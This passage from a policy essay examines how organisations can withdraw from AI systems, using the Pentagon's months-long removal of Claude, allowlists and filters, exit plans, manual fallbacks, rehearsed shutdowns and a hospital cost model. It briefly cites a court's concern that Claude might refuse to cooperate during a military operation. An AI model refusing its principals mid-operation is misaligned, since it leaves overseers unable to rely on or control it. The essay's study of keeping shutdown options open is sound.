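That bet could be sensible for the person making it. Suppose moving an office to another model costs $30,000 and moving back would cost $20,000. If there is a 60% chance that the government will cancel the order before the deadline, moving now costs $30,000 + 0.6 × $20,000 = $42,000 on average. Waiting costs 0.4 × $30,000 = $12,000 on average, as long as nobody punishes the office for waiting. People who expect an order to be temporary therefore have a reason not to prepare to work without the system.

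Staff had some reason to expect a reversal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his determination, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, sent Anthropic's chief executive updated contract language and said they were "very close". In April, according to news reports that the California judge cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Claude model, Mythos. Other parts of the department were trying to remove older Claude models at the time.

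### Conflicting accounts of the transition

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

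Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests, and the last 10% may have included the hardest cases. His estimate also shows that the Pentagon had missed the deadline, since both possible dates had passed.

On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, said it was not clear why this had taken longer than planned. Several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. This use may not have broken the rules, because Davies could grant exemptions.

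The accounts conflict most sharply over Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven when explaining how widely the Pentagon still used Claude in the autumn. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, thought Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven. Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved while some users or older workflows had not, but no source says so.

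Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, agreed with Michael. He said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements he listed included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron.

Each side had reasons to give a biased account. Michael was defending a policy he had argued for. Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models, and Sankar said this ability was driving the company's commercial growth. The anonymous staff and contractors had often chosen Claude themselves or spent months building things with it. People outside the military can't check how changing models affected classified wartime operations.

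These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the complaints to Reuters came in March, when staff were starting to move, while Michael and Sankar were describing the position six or seven months later. The move could have been slow and frustrating even if staff ended up liking the new models just as much. Saunders's estimate looks too pessimistic for the department as a whole, which finished in about seven months, but it may have been right for some systems, because replacing Maven is a bigger job than changing the model inside it.

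An official quoted in Vincent's article, who pays for Claude at home, said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This comparison doesn't show what the Pentagon lost, because the official was describing GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, and blamed its missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Adding Claude to that platform without those features might not have saved the official much time.

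### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | Three days | Since 2024 |
| Depth of integration | Probably shallow for most customers | Deep, including Maven and staff's own agents and workflows |
| Available substitutes | Anthropic's older models, at once | No other company's model on classified systems at first, several by October |
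| Who controlled access | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Will to comply | Anthropic objected but obeyed immediately | Leaders insisted, and some staff delayed |
| Time until use ended | About a day | Just over seven months |
| What happened next | Fable 5 returned after 19 days | The Pentagon was still excluding Claude in November |

Every condition in June favoured a fast stop, so these two cases alone can't show which condition mattered most. The civilian agencies covered by the February order are a useful third case, because they had to remove the same company's product for the same reason.

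Civilian agencies were much faster. On 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended it on the platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", a step that would normally come before the decision to disable a system.

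This suggests that the Pentagon was slow because of how it used Claude, not because federal departments find it especially hard to drop Anthropic. But the civilian agencies weren't fighting a war, and they may have had less to lose. Their withdrawal also didn't have to last. According to MeriTalk, after courts in California and Washington issued split rulings in the spring, Anthropic could keep working with agencies outside the Pentagon while the lawsuits continued.

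The two cases also differed in who controlled access. In June, Anthropic could refuse requests centrally, and customers could not prevent it. In the Pentagon case, the California court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military or its contractor had deployed it, and could not see what users asked it. Claude therefore had to be removed from each system separately.

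Michael originally argued for the designation partly because he feared that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government later abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. If Anthropic had been able to access the Pentagon's systems, it could have ended the military's access to Claude in an afternoon, but this would also have exposed the military to the sudden loss that Anthropic's customers suffered in June.

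The Pentagon's options improved partly because the order forced it to look for substitutes. Michael said the department was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The department can probably now drop any one supplier more easily than it could drop Anthropic.

### Why neither case tests an emergency shutdown

The February order concerned a contract, and the June order concerned people who might get round Fable 5's safeguards. Neither followed a finding that Claude was out of control. On the February order, the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

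The courts disagreed about whether the second order was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law. The court accepted the concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

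Many staff thought the order was pointless, so they had little reason to hurry. They might have given Claude up much faster if they had believed it was dangerous. But a real emergency could also have been harder to handle, because the fault might have affected the replacement models too. The Pentagon could safely move its work to OpenAI and xAI only because its complaint was specific to Anthropic.

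The war and the lawsuits make it harder to interpret the seven months the Pentagon took. The fighting began a day after the order and made any interruption more dangerous, so the Pentagon might have finished sooner in peacetime. The litigation gave staff another reason to wait. Judge Lin ruled exactly six months after Hegseth's announcement, and the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude ten days after winning in the appeals court. Officials may have been waiting for the ruling, or the technical work may have happened to end then.

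Both cases also mostly involved replacing one AI model with another. Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon's analysts had ChatGPT, Grok and other models. Sankar's figures suggest that withdrawing AI entirely would have been much harder. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, which is 4,000 hours of work if they worked 40-hour weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI.

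Sankar's company sells the software, and nobody has independently checked his comparison. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. Without AI, the Pentagon would have had to find far more trained analysts than it was likely to have or accept fewer strikes. In both cases, the only work that people reportedly went back to doing without AI was the searches that staff moved to Excel, and nobody has reported how many searches there were or how much longer they took.

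## Keeping the option to withdraw

Most people who lost a Claude model in 2026 moved to another AI, so few of them found out what they would need to work without one. An organisation that wants to be able to work without AI has to prepare before a warning comes. The hospital's withdrawal cost rose from 20 to 300 because of decisions it made while its software seemed to work well, and different decisions could have kept it lower.

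| Measure | What it makes cheaper | What stays expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting part of a system | Stopping the dangerous use | Stopping everything else |
| A second supplier | Substitution | Working without AI |
| An exit plan | An orderly change of supplier | A sudden stop |
| Staff who practise by hand | A pause, and full withdrawal if there are enough of them | Work that people never did as well as the AI |
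| Rehearsed shutdowns | Any stop, because problems show up early | Problems that appear only after weeks |
| Limits on use | Full withdrawal, because less depends on the AI | Nothing later, but the organisation gives up some benefits from the start |

### Restricting a system in stages

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. It can:

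- block some users, or keep access only for a list of approved ones (an allowlist)
- limit how often people can use the model
- remove a capability, or filter out dangerous answers
- forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shut the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that developers would act sooner, as a precaution, if they had milder options than withdrawing a model. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers came to rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built anything on either.

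A partial restriction also leaves less work for the fallback. In the dependent hospital, 15 patients arrive each hour, and the nurses who can still rank patients by hand can handle only six of them. But if the software's fault affects only elderly patients with chest pain, and one or two of these arrive each hour, the nurses can rank those patients and leave the rest to the software.

If the fault could affect any patient, the nurses could take on 40% of patients immediately and more as their colleagues relearned the job. The other patients would remain exposed to the fault in the meantime.

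Allowlists have a similar drawback. A developer would probably include emergency services and power companies because these organizations would lose most from a sudden stop, but they may also suffer most if the model misbehaves. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a developer cuts off everyone except essential users, who keep getting corrupted answers to about 15% of their requests. In another, the developer rejects an allowlist because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

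Developers have since adopted several of these measures, though not necessarily because of the report. Anthropic used an allowlist for Mythos 5 and a filter for Fable 5, and OpenAI set its 30-minute rule for responding to severe alerts.

Arrangements for customers seem to have changed less. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to let developers restrict a model and to require customers in high-stakes work to keep a fallback. Anthropic's standard terms let it restrict a model, at least when the law prohibits a service, but customers had to find their own replacement in June. O'Brien and colleagues also warned that guaranteeing a minimum level of service could press a developer to put a dangerous model back online, so they recommended emergency exceptions. They suggested that developers could pool their losses from withdrawing models, much as shipowners pool losses through mutual insurance.

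### A second supplier

The June suspension persuaded some firms to prepare for losing a model. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said that his field was seeing better planning than ever. A firm might combine the newest models with older and open-weight ones, and run some on its own computers. An open-weight model would keep working if a supplier failed or a government cut off access, but its developer could not recall it.

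A second supplier protects a firm only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at around the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but all three services going down at once is unusual. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems and blamed them on the failures at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

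Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) says that public information does not show whether the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were connected. SpaceX said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to affected "compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre. OpenAI blamed its own routing error, while some users speculated that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it.

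Even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection that a second supplier provides. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If faults in a shared data centre cause a fifth of each supplier's downtime, both are down about 0.2% of the time, or 18 hours a year.

Two models can also make the same mistakes while both are working. Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. The errors of larger and more accurate models tended to be more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A hospital that bought the two best products might therefore get less protection than one that paired an AI with a simple scoring chart.

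### Exit plans in finance

Banks already have to plan for losing software they depend on. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers technology that financial firms buy from outside suppliers. For any service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients (Springlex, *Article 28 General principles*, 2022). It must write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify an alternative supplier or a way to bring the service in-house.

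DORA probably comes closest in current law to requiring firms to stay able to withdraw from AI. But a bank can comply by moving its data to another AI supplier or running a model on its own computers, so the law mainly makes it easier to replace one AI system with another. A bank could have a good exit plan for every supplier and still have no staff who could check a loan application without AI.

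The official text on EUR-Lex also requires contracts for important services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves. This helps if the bank and its supplier disagree about price, but not if the supplier collapses. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* reports that Los Angeles schools introduced a chatbot called Ed in March 2024, and by July the company behind it had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off. A transition period could even do harm if a model is dangerous, because it obliges the supplier to keep the model running. A government order would presumably override the contract, but a developer acting on its own suspicions might hesitate to shut the model down.

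Before DORA applied, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that many exit plans were poor. In its *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024), 21% of banks reported weaknesses in their contingency and exit plans, compared with 19% in a similar finding (ECB, 2023). Inspectors regularly found that banks had not developed or tested their exit strategies properly. Some banks had never tested whether they could recover from a failure.

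The banks were describing their own plans, so the true share may be higher. Their suppliers depend on other companies too. In a survey reported in CFOtech UK's *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (2025), almost 80% of financial firms had not checked whether their technology suppliers could cope with losing a critical supplier of their own. Escode, which helped run the survey, sells protection against this problem, but a bank could still easily miss that its software supplier relies on a single AI model.

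### People who can take over

Airlines have long experience of keeping people able to do a machine's job. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that pilots' errors in manual flying were increasing, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on suitable flights. An FAA rule also gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators for emergencies they must handle manually, such as stalls.

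Encouragement alone had uncertain results. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate way to assess how well they could do it. An airline could therefore appear to follow the guidance while its pilots rarely practised.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that how well airline pilots handled a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If nurses are similar, they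 are unlikely to forget how to fill in the form but may get worse at deciding which patient is sicker, so they should practise making that decision.

Airlines can keep pilots able to fly without automation because regulators require regular training and simulators let pilots make mistakes safely. A firm that uses AI to write contracts has no such training requirement and no simulator.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to go back to manual work without warning. On 19 March 2019, attackers encrypted its computers and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay, disconnected its network and restored its systems from backups over the following weeks.

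Norsk Hydro's smelters kept producing at close to their normal rate with more manual work, but the division that makes shaped aluminium products ran at about half its capacity in the first days and at 70% to 80% a week after the attack. Some plants used paper instructions, and retired workers came back to help run machines the old way. Other production lines had to stop. The company put its losses for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner, or roughly $65 million to $75 million.

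This is good evidence that a large company can return to manual work and survive. But the retired workers could help only because they had done the job before the computers arrived, and in 20 years there may be no such workers left. The software the company lost was also ordinary. It handled orders and controlled machines, but it did not make judgements that the staff had never learned to make.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

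An organisation may not know whether a manual procedure works until someone tries it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has an interest in the result.

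A rehearsal should test whether an organisation can stop the system and whether people can do the work afterwards. Stopping the system is mostly a technical task. In guidance published in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that staff may have to cut an agent's network access and its links to the model behind it, as well as stop its own processes, according to Gulf News. Staff also need to check unfinished transactions before anyone restarts the agent, and to agree in advance who can approve the restart.

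The second part shows the consequences of withdrawal. Suppose the hospital turns off its ranking software for an eight-hour shift and finds that its nurses can rank 12 patients an hour while 15 arrive. By the end of the shift, 24 patients are waiting. While it can still turn the software back on, the hospital learns that it needs at least one more trained nurse on each shift.

A rehearsal of working without AI can easily be too gentle. If the hospital holds it on a quiet night, the nurses will cope, even if the longer queue on a Friday evening would overwhelm them. Staff may also turn to another chatbot, as Italian programmers did in 2023, so the rehearsal has to block substitutes as well.

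No organisation can rehearse everything, so it has to decide what must continue. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann calls the services a firm needs to stay in operation the "minimum viable company". A firm can delay restoring an experimental chatbot, but perhaps not an AI at the centre of its customer service. A spare model is useless if it can't log in, so the firm also has to recover the accounts and passwords that its AI agents use.

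### Work with no fallback

For some work, no fallback would be good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. They think limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on people to take over. A crew called in after an AI failed might have only minutes to understand what had happened, and could not undo a launch. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

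In less extreme cases, a limit is more suitable than a ban. The hospital could plan for no more patients than its nurses can rank by hand. If each shift has four nurses who can each rank four patients an hour, the limit is 16 patients an hour. The hospital could still use the software for every patient, but it would have to turn down ambulances from the neighbouring town until it had trained a fifth nurse.

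Such a limit means giving up definite benefits to avoid a danger that may never come. Some people in the town would wait longer for treatment. But limits are easiest to set before anyone relies on exceeding them, and many firms may still be able to set them that early. The analyst Johnny Yu told ITPro that AI usually speeds up a firm's applications rather than being a core part of how they work.

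### How countries gave up CFCs and leaded petrol

Societies have twice withdrawn chemicals they used almost everywhere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. Lead in petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer | Doctors warned in the 1920s that lead would poison the public |
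| Main substitutes | Other propellants, new refrigerants, water-based cleaning | Petrol refined or blended to avoid knocking without lead |
| End of general use in the United States | 1996 | 1996 |
| End in the last countries | 2010 | 2021 |
| Who paid | Manufacturers and their customers, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Refiners and drivers |
| Uses that lasted longer | Asthma inhalers | Small aircraft |

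Countries gave up CFCs one use at a time. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, when manufacturers could already use cheap propellants such as butane. Replacing them in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was enough demand. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 helped create that demand by requiring countries to halve their use of CFCs. The prospect of a ban helped produce the substitutes that made the complete phase-out under later amendments affordable.

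Developing countries had until 2010 to change over, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer countries' factories do so. Without the fund, poorer countries would have borne a high cost to solve a problem that richer ones had mostly caused.

The switch to unleaded petrol depended on replacing cars. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they needed unleaded petrol. Older cars could keep using leaded petrol until their owners scrapped them. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a further sharp cut in lead would cost about $600 million a year and bring benefits worth several times as much.

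Some people resisted the switch to unleaded petrol. Some drivers put leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded because it was cheaper. Innospec, which made the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly a century after the first warnings.

Both cases show that a society can give up something it depends on. But people gave up only a chemical. Their refrigerators still kept food cold, their cars still ran, and they had no old skills to relearn. Replacing one dangerous AI model with a safe one would be a similar task, but giving up AI altogether would be more like giving up refrigeration.

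The ozone layer thinned over decades, so a nine-year phase-out of CFCs in rich countries was fast enough, but an AI that was attacking banks would need to stop within hours. Enforcement would also be harder, because scientists can detect banned CFCs by sampling the air but can't find a copied AI model that way. In 2018 they noticed from air samples that emissions of one CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

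Many of the refrigerants that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back on those too.

### Whether a hospital should keep a manual team

The hospital now has to decide whether to pay for nurses who can take over from its software. The numbers that follow are invented. Each nurse can rank four patients an hour, so the hospital needs four nurses on every shift to rank 15 patients an hour. With 21 eight-hour shifts a week, that makes 84 nurse-shifts, or full-time work for 17 nurses. The hospital decides to keep 30 nurses practised at ranking patients, to allow for illness, holidays and resignations.

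Each of the 30 spends one shift a month ranking patients by hand, which together comes to 2,880 hours a year. At £40 an hour this costs about £115,000, and keeping the forms and protocol up to date brings the total to about £120,000.

If one unit in the earlier examples is worth £10,000, withdrawing the software costs £3 million without a manual team. The harm the software could do is £10 million. The team doesn't make a stop free, because the hospital would still have to cover the nurses' other work and some patients would wait longer. Suppose it cuts the cost to £800,000. Leaving pauses aside, the hospital can expect these savings:

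| What happens | Chance each year | Loss without the team | Loss with the team | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software becomes unavailable for months | 4% | £3 million | £800,000 | £88,000 |
| A warning puts the chance of harm at 10% | 10% | £1 million, because the hospital keeps the software on | £800,000, because it withdraws it | £20,000 |
| A warning puts the chance of harm at 40% | 2% | £3 million, because it withdraws the software | £800,000, because it withdraws it | £44,000 |

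The savings add up to £152,000, which is £32,000 more than the team costs. More than half of the savings come from cases where the hospital loses the software involuntarily, for example because the supplier collapses or a government orders a stop, so the hospital should think hardest about that risk. If the chance of such a loss were below about 2.5% a year, the team would cost more than it saved.

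Now suppose patients bear most of the harm and the hospital bears only a quarter, but the hospital still pays the whole cost of a stop. It would ignore the 10% warning with or without a team. It would respond to the 40% warning only with a team, which would save it just £200,000. The team is worth about £92,000 a year to the hospital, so the hospital will not pay £120,000 for it. But the team is still worth £152,000 to the hospital and its patients together. A health service could solve this by paying £28,000 or more towards the team, or a regulator could require one.

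The team also loses value if the practice becomes a formality. Suppose nurses start copying the software's rankings on their practice shifts, and the cost of a stop gradually rises to £1.9 million. The hospital would still pay £120,000 a year but would get only £66,000 worth of protection. It could fail to notice this for years unless it rehearses a shutdown.

Practising could also harm patients if the nurses are less accurate than the software. To limit this harm, a nurse could rank each patient before seeing the software's ranking, and the hospital could act on whichever ranking is more urgent. This would slow the nurses down but give the hospital a regular check on the software. The nurses might have noticed the fault with chest pain much earlier this way, a benefit the table leaves out.

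A fallback may also encourage the hospital to rely more on the software. Managers who know they have a manual team may feel safe accepting twice as many patients. Ranking 30 patients an hour by hand would take eight nurses on every shift, or 34 full-time nurses, and the hospital has only 30. The same team would no longer be able to take over from the software.

The economist Sam Peltzman claimed a similar effect in 1975. He argued that Americans drove safer cars more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit, but later studies mostly found a smaller response. Heavier use isn't necessarily a mistake, since the extra patients may be getting good care. But when the hospital decides to accept them, it has to account for how much more disruptive withdrawal would be, and it has to train the extra nurses before the patients arrive.
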